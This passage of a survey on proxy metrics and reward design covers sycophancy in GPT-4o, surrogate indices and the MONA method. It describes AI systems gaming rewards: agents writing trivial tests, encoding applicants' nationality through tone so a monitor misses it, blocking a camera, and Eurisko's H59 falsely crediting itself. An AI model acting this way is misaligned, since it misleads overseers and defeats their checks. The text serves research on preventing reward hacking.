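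Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

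In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may be only part of the remedy, because someone who enjoys flattery may still rate it highly a month later. The ratings were probably a poor measure to reward, even apart from being collected early. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. Its account is an early assessment of several changes made together, so it doesn't establish how much of the damage the ratings caused.

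### Holdout groups that last for years

A company can look for harm that builds slowly by withholding its changes from a random group of users for months or years. Comparing this holdout group with everyone else shows the combined effect of many changes, each of which may have passed its own short test. It doesn't show which changes caused any harm.

Since 2013, Facebook has kept one such group, about 0.5 per cent of its users, who see almost no advertisements. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 people from this group and from among ordinary users. They offered each person money to give up Facebook for a month, and told them that some of the offers would be real.

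People who saw advertisements spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook than people who did not. Yet the median payment needed to make someone leave for a month was $31.04 with advertisements and $31.95 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company that used time spent as a proxy for value to users would have concluded that advertisements made Facebook noticeably worse, but the payments suggest that any such effect was small.

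Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook. The survey also appeared in people's news feeds, so it could not reach anyone who had already left because of the advertisements.

Short experiments can greatly underestimate long-term effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 21-month test by Huang and colleagues on the music service Pandora, in which extra audio advertisements reduced listening about three times as much as a one-month test would have suggested.

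### Predicting the long run from early results

When waiting is impractical, a company can choose early metrics because they predict the later outcome. Athey and colleagues combine several of them into a surrogate index. They need one set of data from the experiment, with early results only, and another from elsewhere that includes both early and long-term results. From the second set, they estimate the expected long-term outcome Y for a person with early results s and background x:

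index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. The average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group is the estimated long-term effect, provided that three assumptions hold:

- The treatment is random, or as good as random once background is taken into account.
- Surrogacy holds, meaning that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the early results. Among people with the same early results and background, knowing who received the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.
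- The two sets of data are comparable, so the same early results predict the same long-term outcome in both.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid the long-term results for Riverside and estimated the index using data from three other places in California. The table compares its predictions with a naive forecast that assumes the early effect will last.

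| Quarters of early data | Naive forecast (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect, while the naive forecast was nearly twice as high. But with only one quarter of data (the first row), the index gave 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which was precise but badly wrong. The early data could not have exposed the mistake, since the method's assumptions cannot be tested without the missing long-term results, as Athey and colleagues prove. They therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several past studies.

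### When a system optimises the surrogate

A surrogate that worked for past changes can fail once a system starts searching for changes that raise it. Suppose past data from a news site show that each extra article a reader opens in the first week is associated with 2 more days of use over the next year. A change that adds 3 articles should then add 6 days. But if the change works by using misleading headlines, and the resulting loss of trust reduces use by 8 days, the net effect is a loss of 2 days. Surrogacy fails here because the loss of trust reduces later use without reducing the number of articles opened in the first week.

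Changes like this may be rare when designers choose changes for other reasons, but a system that tries thousands and keeps whatever raises the number of articles opened will favour them. Such a system can also break comparability, by producing behaviour that the old data don't cover or by changing what users want. Athey and colleagues use clickbait as an example and suggest combining clicks with time spent on the site. This makes the surrogate harder to raise without improving the outcome it stands for, though a system can learn to raise both clicks and time.

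A chatbot experiment at Meta illustrates the risk. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a quick signal that predicted whether new users would still be active 8 to 14 days after they started, and chose the Love reaction, a heart emoji. A 10-percentage-point rise in a user's share of Love reactions was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. They trained a reward model to predict these reactions. Across ten chatbot versions that had not been optimised for the model's scores, those scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in Love reactions.

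Then they trained chatbots to score highly on it, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the strongest Love reward received 28 per cent more Love reactions, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It also said goodbye too often, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. Users tend to leave a Love reaction when they close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

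With a weaker Love reward, reactions rose by 9.7 per cent and helpfulness fell by 4 per cent, so moderate optimisation did less damage. The live test compared reactions but not retention, so it does not show whether either version kept more users.

A company can limit this problem by continuing to measure long-term outcomes directly for some of its changes, including changes that scored well on the surrogate index, and re-estimating the index when its predictions don't match the results. The company has to keep those outcomes as a held-out test.

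### Training on later feedback

Standard training from human feedback asks people to judge a reply on the spot, so it doesn't measure how well the advice works once someone acts on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) gives this as a reason to collect judgements over time.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of feedback using chatbots that gave shopping advice. A larger language model played the customer. It rated one chatbot's advice at the end of the conversation and the other's after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it had bought had the required resolution. The simulation didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so the second chatbot gained nothing by raising false hopes.

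The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs. Utility ranges from −1 for buying an unsuitable product to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Later rating | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
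| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the chatbots. This is strong evidence for waiting before collecting ratings, but the setting was unusually easy because one fact determines whether the advice was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

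Tests on recommender systems, which choose what users see next, have been larger but have found smaller effects. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest recommender trained partly on whether users returned to items they had seen before. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent, with larger gains over seven days than on the same day. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that training a system on the long-run value of the relationship between viewers and authors raised watch time on the video platform Kuaishou by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent.

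Direct comparisons between short-term and long-term objectives are still rare. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) describes a test on the Japanese job-matching site Wantedly Visit that compared a recommender designed to keep users with one designed to make as many matches as possible. But the test lasted only four weeks, and it counted users as lost if they did not return during that time.

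Retention can itself be a poor objective, because a retention metric can count harmful use as a success. *Position* (2026), which argues for chatbots that serve users' well-being, cites a widely reported case in which a user talked to a chatbot for days while neglecting food and sleep.

### Reasons to keep short-term metrics

Long-term metrics are often too noisy to guide individual decisions. In a seven-day test on Kuaishou, *SWIM* (2026) found gains of 0.351 per cent in time spent on the app (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.42) and 0.048 per cent in seven-day retention (0.01 to 0.09). Measuring the retention gain with the same relative precision would take roughly 15 times as many users. Longer tests don't always help. Kohavi and colleagues found that the confidence intervals for several of Bing's key metrics did not shrink as an experiment went on.

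It is also hard to tell which recommendation brought a user back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason to look for earlier signals. The relationship between several shallow signals and later activity changed sign once the analysis allowed for how many items a user had seen, but saving items and engaging deeply with varied content still predicted higher activity. If surrogacy holds, a good surrogate can give a more precise estimate than the outcome it replaces, because it leaves out later variation unrelated to the treatment. In the job-training study, the six-quarter index reduced the standard error by 35 per cent.

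Short-term metrics often agree with later results. When the recommender in *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) replaced its predecessor in a live test, page views and clicks rose by about 3 per cent, and retention after 14 and 30 days rose by 0.04 and 0.05 per cent. A company that waited a month to approve every change would make far fewer improvements. Similarly, the full-horizon tuner of Clarke and colleagues fell behind because it could update its settings so rarely.

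Bing has also had a quick result that lasted. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same main title as the 2012 paper, Kohavi describes a new layout for advertisement titles that set off an alert within hours because revenue was suspiciously high. The layout had raised revenue by 12 per cent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and repeated tests over a long period confirmed the gain. The bug had raised revenue by more than twice as much, so revenue alone would have ranked it above the new layout. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of the book, Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, and the new layout did not significantly harm them.

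## Short horizons as a deliberate safeguard

Short-term metrics are quick and precise, and sometimes they also make a system safer. Some ways of raising a reward need preparation, as when a robot covers a camera so that it can later break a rule unseen. With a short horizon, training does not credit the preparation with the later gain, so the system has no incentive to learn it. However, a short horizon can also slow learning and hide harm that appears later.

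### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-step reward hack as one that needs at least two actions, which earn the high return only together. The paper's training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), targets only these hacks. It does not address flattery, for example, because an agent can flatter a user in a single reply.

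In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to pick the action aₜ with the highest expected value of

r(sₜ, aₜ) + γr(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

Under MONA, it learns to pick the action with the highest value of

r_now(sₜ, aₜ) + r_approval(sₜ, aₜ)

Here r_now is the immediate reward, and r_approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another model, and must make this judgement without seeing the outcome. Rewards from later steps never count towards the current action.

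Suppose covering a camera reduces the agent's reward by 0.01 now and lets it earn an extra 1 ten steps later. With γ = 0.99, the move is worth about 0.89 under ordinary reinforcement learning. Under MONA, it is worth −0.01 plus the overseer's approval. An overseer who sees no point in covering the camera gives no approval, so the agent has no reason to do it, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the move as tampering. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

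Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what. When a MONA agent acts, its objective gives it an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control both current and later ones. The theorem is about incentives, so it doesn't guarantee that a MONA agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. The agent may find one by chance, or may have picked up the tendency before MONA training.

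### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments they built to make multi-step hacking possible. In each environment, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a function that returned its input unchanged. It earned a higher measured reward than the MONA agent but did much worse on held-out tests.

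Another environment used made-up loan applications. The model first summarised an application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It earned +1 for matching the recorded decision and −1 otherwise. In the data, nationality always predicted the decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. An agent that didn't use nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4, and the ordinary agent averaged more.

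When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never noticed this. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still hid the applicant's nationality. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

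The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarises published data in which a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5 per cent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 per cent of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

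Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. They started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed this behaviour about as quickly as it had taught the intended behaviour from scratch.

The programming result is harder to interpret. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), Filan asked Lindner, one of MONA's designers, why a MONA agent wouldn't write trivial tests too, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably also gave higher scores to thorough ones, although it was instructed to judge only correctness. The team had not tried a scorer that judged correctness alone. MONA removed the extra reward for trivial tests, but the incentive to write good ones had to come from something else.

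Lindner also said the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each. The team tried a fourth environment, an auction in which agents bid against each other, but left it out of the main results because agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

### The cost in performance

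Because MONA doesn't maximise total reward, agents trained with it will usually earn less reward. This is an advantage if the extra reward would have come from hacking, but it means worse performance if the reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's Move 37 as something that would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because human experts didn't foresee its value.

Filan doubts that this example shows a hard limit. Strong players took the move seriously once they saw it, and in his experience about ten moves of lookahead are often enough to understand a surprising move by a computer. He suggests training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a good amateur, then measuring how far it surpasses its overseer. This would directly test how much playing strength is lost by training on approval, in a game where the true reward is known.

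Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. But if the horizon was too long, it learned to block the camera. Lindner put the workable range at roughly 5 to 15 steps. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were still safe. The safe limit therefore depends on how many steps the shortest hack takes, which a designer usually doesn't know.

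Lengthening the horizon doesn't always improve performance. Suppose one path gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100, and another gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, picks the second path and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead picks the first path again. This example is one reason the researchers could not prove a general rule about horizon length and safety.

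MONA's developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. Lindner notes that chatbot training based on ratings of single replies is already close to MONA. For agents that work for hours, it matters more whether a designer approves the approach every hour or rewards only the final result.

### When selection restores the long horizon

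MONA controls how one agent learns from its rewards, but in a self-tuning system the outer loop may still respond to consequences that the agent's own training ignores.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in learners that can change their own future data. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist. They were concerned that changing the training method could reveal the incentive even if the reward stayed the same.

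They built a small test from the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step is as follows:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting raises its immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should defect. They treat cooperation as undesirable in this test because it means the agent is sacrificing reward now to influence its own future.

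Agents trained without an outer loop almost always passed. In other runs, population-based training, which copies better learners over worse ones, tuned the learning rates. Many of these populations learned to cooperate, although the rewards and the discount factor were the same. This happened more often with large populations and frequent selection.

Cooperation emerges partly because the outer loop compares learners after several steps, when earlier cooperation has already increased their rewards. Cooperation appeared again when the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over several steps, but disappeared when that loop counted only one step.

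Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it selected after every step. According to the researchers, this happens because a learner's current reward also reflects its past actions. A learner that has been cooperating for a while earns 0, and one that has been defecting earns −0.5. Selecting for current reward therefore favours the cooperator, even though defecting would earn either of them more at that moment.

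The same correlation can mislead a learner without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, again with a discount factor of zero. Because the agent usually repeated its previous action, it mostly received a reward of 0 when it cooperated and −0.5 when it defected. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to mainly cooperate. The researchers had chosen starting conditions that made this possible, and without them the agent always learned to defect. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not always make a learner myopic.

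### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose running several copies of the environment and moving each learner to a different copy at every step. With N learners and N copies, learner i is in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. A learner that cooperates still gives up 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner enters that copy next. Cooperators therefore tend to score worse than defectors, and selection removes them. This works only if there are more learners than steps between selections. Otherwise, a learner could return to a copy it has already influenced before the outer loop compares the learners.

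Context swapping brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. None of the Q-learning runs with context swapping ended up mainly cooperating.

The safeguard failed in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users stayed if they liked what they saw. Population-based training selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster than without selection, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At the same accuracy, recommenders under selection caused more change than those without it when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below.

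Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies drift apart, so the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another. A company would have the same difficulty with real users, who are not interchangeable. Because the simulation assumed that recommendations change users, it shows only that selection can increase this effect, not how large the effect is on a real site.

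Later theory studies this kind of feedback as performative prediction. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use produces. Ordinary retraining takes each new data set as given, while a search for the optimal model can also favour a model for how it changes the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends both ideas to a world that also changes for unrelated reasons, and analyses when repeated retraining can keep up. For a news site, such outside changes make it harder to tell whether the recommender caused a shift in users' interests.

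### Myopic components and the process that selects them

A component is myopic if its own training ignores later consequences, and a selection process is myopic if it ignores them when choosing components. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues show that myopic components don't ensure a myopic selection process, and the proof for MONA covers only the myopia of components.

Camera Dropbox shows how a self-tuning system could lose the protection of a short horizon. A MONA agent earns 1 point for one box, while an agent with a longer horizon can earn 2 by blocking the camera. If an outer loop adjusts the horizon to raise the measured reward, it will lengthen the horizon until the agent learns to block the camera. The self-tuning actor-critic of Zahavy and colleagues already adjusts its own discount factor. Even with a fixed horizon, an outer loop that compares agents by their total reward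 will favour any that happen to block the camera.

Replacing total reward with total approval doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that makes its overseer easier to please early in a task will collect more approval later, and selection will favour it. A more promising design would fix the horizon so that the outer loop can't change it, and would score each agent on single steps in situations that other agents had created. This applies the idea behind context swapping to MONA. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test MONA inside an outer loop, so there is no direct evidence on how well this design would work.

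A design with a short outer horizon would also give up much of what a longer one offers, such as the credit an agent gets in the Huxley-Gödel Machine for its descendants' results. Rewarding preparation through later scores rewards harmful preparation as well as useful preparation, unless the designer has some other way to tell them apart.

### Approval as a proxy

MONA relies on an overseer's approval to make that separation, but approval is also a proxy. According to the theorem itself, the agent has an incentive to control its current approval, for example by making a bad action look promising. In the programming environment, agents sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which takes only one step. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty on long code. They argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, because the agent has fewer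 opportunities to mislead the overseer or move into unfamiliar situations.

Approval becomes less safe the more it depends on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The hack returned even though the agent was still optimising one step at a time. The agent learned to convey nationality through tone, which influenced the frozen model.

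The later feedback that worked well in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues can also reward an agent for arranging an outcome that only looks good. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer to rely on foresight and to deal with single-step deception by other means, such as giving the overseer better tools.

A more accurate forecast can also make approval worse. If a prediction market supplied the approval in the loan task, traders might notice the coded nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

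Filan says the danger comes from an overseer who can foresee the high reward but not the bad way of reaching it. An overseer who foresees neither gives the hack no special approval, and one who foresees both rejects it. Filan's example, from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, is an AI writing a book. The overseer approves the opening paragraph because the book will probably sell well, without realising that the book will turn into propaganda for AI.

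Lindner accepted that a policy of this kind could score best under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. The agent would have to come across early steps that looked good to the overseer, and he expected most preparation for a hack to look odd or pointless. The disagreement is therefore about how often harmful preparation looks useful in advance, and experiments on small grids can't settle that.

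### Whether overseers can foresee enough

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that the researchers had trained on the correct reward, which a designer wouldn't normally have. Adding random errors to it did surprisingly little harm. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, although it hacked less than with very noisy approval. Random errors are a mild test, however, because they don't consistently favour any one hack. Lindner considers systematic bias a bigger concern, and the team didn't test it.

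Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

That result is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails at everything has few chances to hack. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back. Heath also reused the published data for the original comparison between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning, so matching that comparison is not an independent replication.

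Self-modification makes the overseer's task harder still. Filan points out that an overseer may approve an action that starts another optimiser, knowing what the optimiser will pursue but not how. Approving a change to an agent's learning rule poses much the same problem. An engineer can see that the new rule will probably raise the benchmark score, but may not know which behaviours will raise it.

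## Rewarding the parts of a system

A benchmark score measures a whole system, but a system that tunes several parts separately needs a reward for each of them. Working out how much each part contributed to a shared result is called credit assignment. When it is done badly, a part can raise its own reward while making the whole system worse. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people pursuing their own interests ruin a shared resource.

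Suppose ten parts of a system can send data through a shared channel, and its total output with n users is n(12 − n). If the users are rewarded with equal shares of the output, each receives 12 − n. Even the tenth user receives 2, so all ten parts join, and the output is 20. With six users, the output would be 36. A seventh user would receive 5 but reduce the reward of each of the other six by 1, so the total would fall to 35.

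### Eurisko and heuristic H59

A part can also raise its reward by falsifying the record of which parts contributed. The classic case comes from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find useful ideas, and could apply them to each other to produce new ones. Each heuristic had a worth between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been, and other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to heuristics with a higher worth. The program tracked credit by name. Lenat's *Starting EURISKO* (1981), a log of one run, lists tasks with a tag naming the heuristic to credit.

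In *EURISKO* (1983, p. 90), Lenat reports that one of the first heuristics the program created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. He was excited but couldn't see what made it so good. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The conjectures may have been good, so checking their quality would not have exposed the problem.

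This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. In one experiment, Eurisko also produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This fault needed no repair because Eurisko eliminated that heuristic among the first.

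Eurisko's scores also depended on a person. While the program was designing fleets for a war game, Lenat reviewed its results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removed heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked. The fleet won a national tournament in 1981, and Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. Some of the best designs exploited loopholes in the game's rules. For example, damage to a crew of 101 reduced it to 100, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. Loopholes were welcome there because the aim was to win the game, but H59 had exploited one in Eurisko's own scoring.

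Lenat's account of H59 is a single paragraph, with no figures for how much the heuristic harmed the program's work. Outsiders couldn't examine Eurisko's code for decades. According to a page on the online forum LessWrong, it turned up in Stanford's archives only after Lenat's death in 2023. Retellings also differ slightly from the original. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) say the heuristic claimed to have created other successful heuristics, while Lenat writes of conjectures.

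Miller and Drexler accept that a protected layer can stop this kind of cheating, but only if it contains every heuristic that assigns worth, which would prevent a large part of the program from improving. They also expect that banning direct self-reward would lead to kickbacks. If one heuristic regularly gives another a high rating, the second gains by passing resources back, since this gives a favourable judge more influence. They inferred this from the incentives and did not observe it in Eurisko.

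### Paying for the difference a part makes

In the channel example, every part's contribution is on record, but an equal share ignores the cost to the others. Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward includes that cost. It pays a part the whole system's result minus the result without that part:

Dᵢ = G(all parts) − G(all parts except i)

For a channel with n users, this is

n(12 − n) − (n − 1)(13 − n) = 13 − 2n

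The sixth user receives 1 and a seventh would receive −1, so six parts join and the output reaches its maximum of 36.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *A Survey of Collectives*, judge the reward of a part by two criteria. The first is alignment, which they call factoredness. A part that changes its behaviour to raise its own reward must also raise the result of the whole. The difference reward meets this criterion because the part's behaviour does not affect the subtracted term, so any change in that behaviour changes the part's reward and the result of the whole by the same amount.

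The second criterion is learnability, how strongly a part's reward responds to its own actions compared with the other parts' actions. Rewarding every part with the whole result, G, gives perfect alignment and would also keep the seventh user out of the channel. But in a large system, a part can hardly detect its own effect on G. Tumer and Wolpert compare this to stock options, which work better in small companies because employees there can see how their work affects the share price.

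Suppose each of the nine other parts uses the channel at random half the time. Joining then raises the total by 2 on average, but the others' choices change the total by several units from one round to the next. A part rewarded with the total needs 4.5 times as many rounds to measure the gain of 2 as precisely as a part given the difference reward. If the system has ten such channels and rewards every part with the channels' combined output, each part needs 47 times as many rounds.

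Tumer and Wolpert report that in a variant of a standard problem about people choosing when to visit a crowded bar, difference rewards sometimes did orders of magnitude better than rewarding everyone for the whole result. Difference rewards also improved the routing of data through networks. Instead of removing a part to make the comparison, a designer can replace its action with a fixed default or an average of its usual actions, and the reward stays aligned. In Tumer and Wolpert's experience, the average almost always gave far better results than removal.

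The main practical difficulty is finding out what would have happened without the part. In the channel example, a formula gives the answer. Elsewhere, the system may have to run again under different conditions. Wolpert and Lawson's *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics* describes this as often expensive. An estimate can replace the second run, but errors in it can break the alignment.

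The difference reward also holds the other parts fixed, but in a self-tuning system they may all change together. If all ten parts start in the channel, each receives −7. If they all respond at once, they all leave. Joining alone would then earn each part 11, so they all come back. Updating one part at a time avoids this cycle but takes longer.

Even then, the system may settle on a set of parts that no single change would improve, although a joint change would. If a new memory format is useful only with a new search tool, neither earns a reward when the system tries it alone. Two parts that do the same job also receive zero reward, because removing either one alone makes no difference. A system that deleted every part with zero reward would therefore lose that function altogether.

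### Payments between parts

Parts can also reward each other for useful work, which avoids calculating what would have happened without them. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes such a scheme for programs made of if–then rules. Each rule has a strength, and when several rules fit the current situation, each bids a fraction of its strength. The highest bidders act. A winning rule transfers the strength it bid to the rules whose messages allowed it to act, and it receives strength in turn from the rules that it enables. When the environment gives a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally.

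Suppose rule A prepares the way for rule B, and B's action brings in a reward of 50 from the environment. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength. In the first run, A passes 10 to the rules before it and receives 10 from B, so its strength stays at 100. B passes 10 to A and receives 50, which raises its strength to 140. In the second run, B bids 14, so A gains 4. With repetition, both strengths approach 500, where each rule receives as much as it passes on.

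A rule that sends the same message as A without doing the preparation often gets nothing back for its bid, because B can't act. Each time this happens, the rule loses a tenth of its strength, and it eventually stops winning. But reward moves back only one step per run, so a rule that acts 20 steps before the reward gets credit only after about 20 runs. Holland suggests shortening this delay with general rules that stay active through a whole plan and pass credit directly to the rule that started it.

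The equal sharing of outside rewards leaves a loophole. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that a rule can profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm. Their own system, the Hayek machine, gives each reward a single owner. It consists of many small programs, called agents, each with its own money, and it works through a series of auctions:

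1. Each agent simulates its own program on the current state of the problem and estimates the value of the state it would reach.
2. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder wins.
3. The winner pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and then acts.
4. It keeps any reward from the outside world and receives the winning bid in the next auction.

Wealthy agents create mutated copies of themselves in return for a share of the copies' profits. The system removes agents whose money falls below their starting capital.

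For example, three agents might solve a problem worth 10 by bidding 3, 6 and 8 in turn. The first makes a profit of 3 and the others make 2 each. Together they earn 7, which is the outside reward minus the first bid, because each later bid is paid by one agent to another. If the second agent had left the problem in such a bad state that the next bid was only 1, it would have lost 5.

Because money is conserved in these payments, an agent can't create credit for itself or its partners. Adding its name to a list of discoverers, as H59 did, would earn it nothing unless another agent paid for the entry. Agents that only pay each other gain nothing as a group, and a small tax on computation eventually bankrupts them. For this reason, Miller and Drexler had proposed a conserved currency for programs like Eurisko. The heuristics that judge other heuristics could then keep evolving, while an outside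 funder paid only for final results.

Baum and Durdanovic tested what happens when money isn't conserved. In runs where agents could create money, the system learned to exploit this without solving the hard problems. If too much money leaked out, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. They also tested the auction rule, using a task where the system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks. When they chose winners at random, with higher bids only improving the odds, the system never got past six blocks. The normal version solved almost all random problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while the competing methods stopped at eight or fewer. This is good evidence that the payment rules matter, though it comes from a few kinds of puzzle.

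The Hayek machine makes ownership clear by selling the whole problem to one agent at a time, so it doesn't suit ten parts using a channel at once. Miller and Drexler expect fraud, monopolies and public goods to remain problems in computational markets. A shared note that helps every agent is a public good, and each agent would prefer that another paid for it. The system also has to protect the account balances from tampering. Like difference rewards, conserved payments don't correct a flawed score for the whole system.

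### Credit in teams of language models

In a team of language-model agents, the agents reuse and rewrite each other's work, so each agent's contribution is hard to isolate. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the contribution attribution problem. If every agent receives the same final reward, some may do little and rely on the rest.

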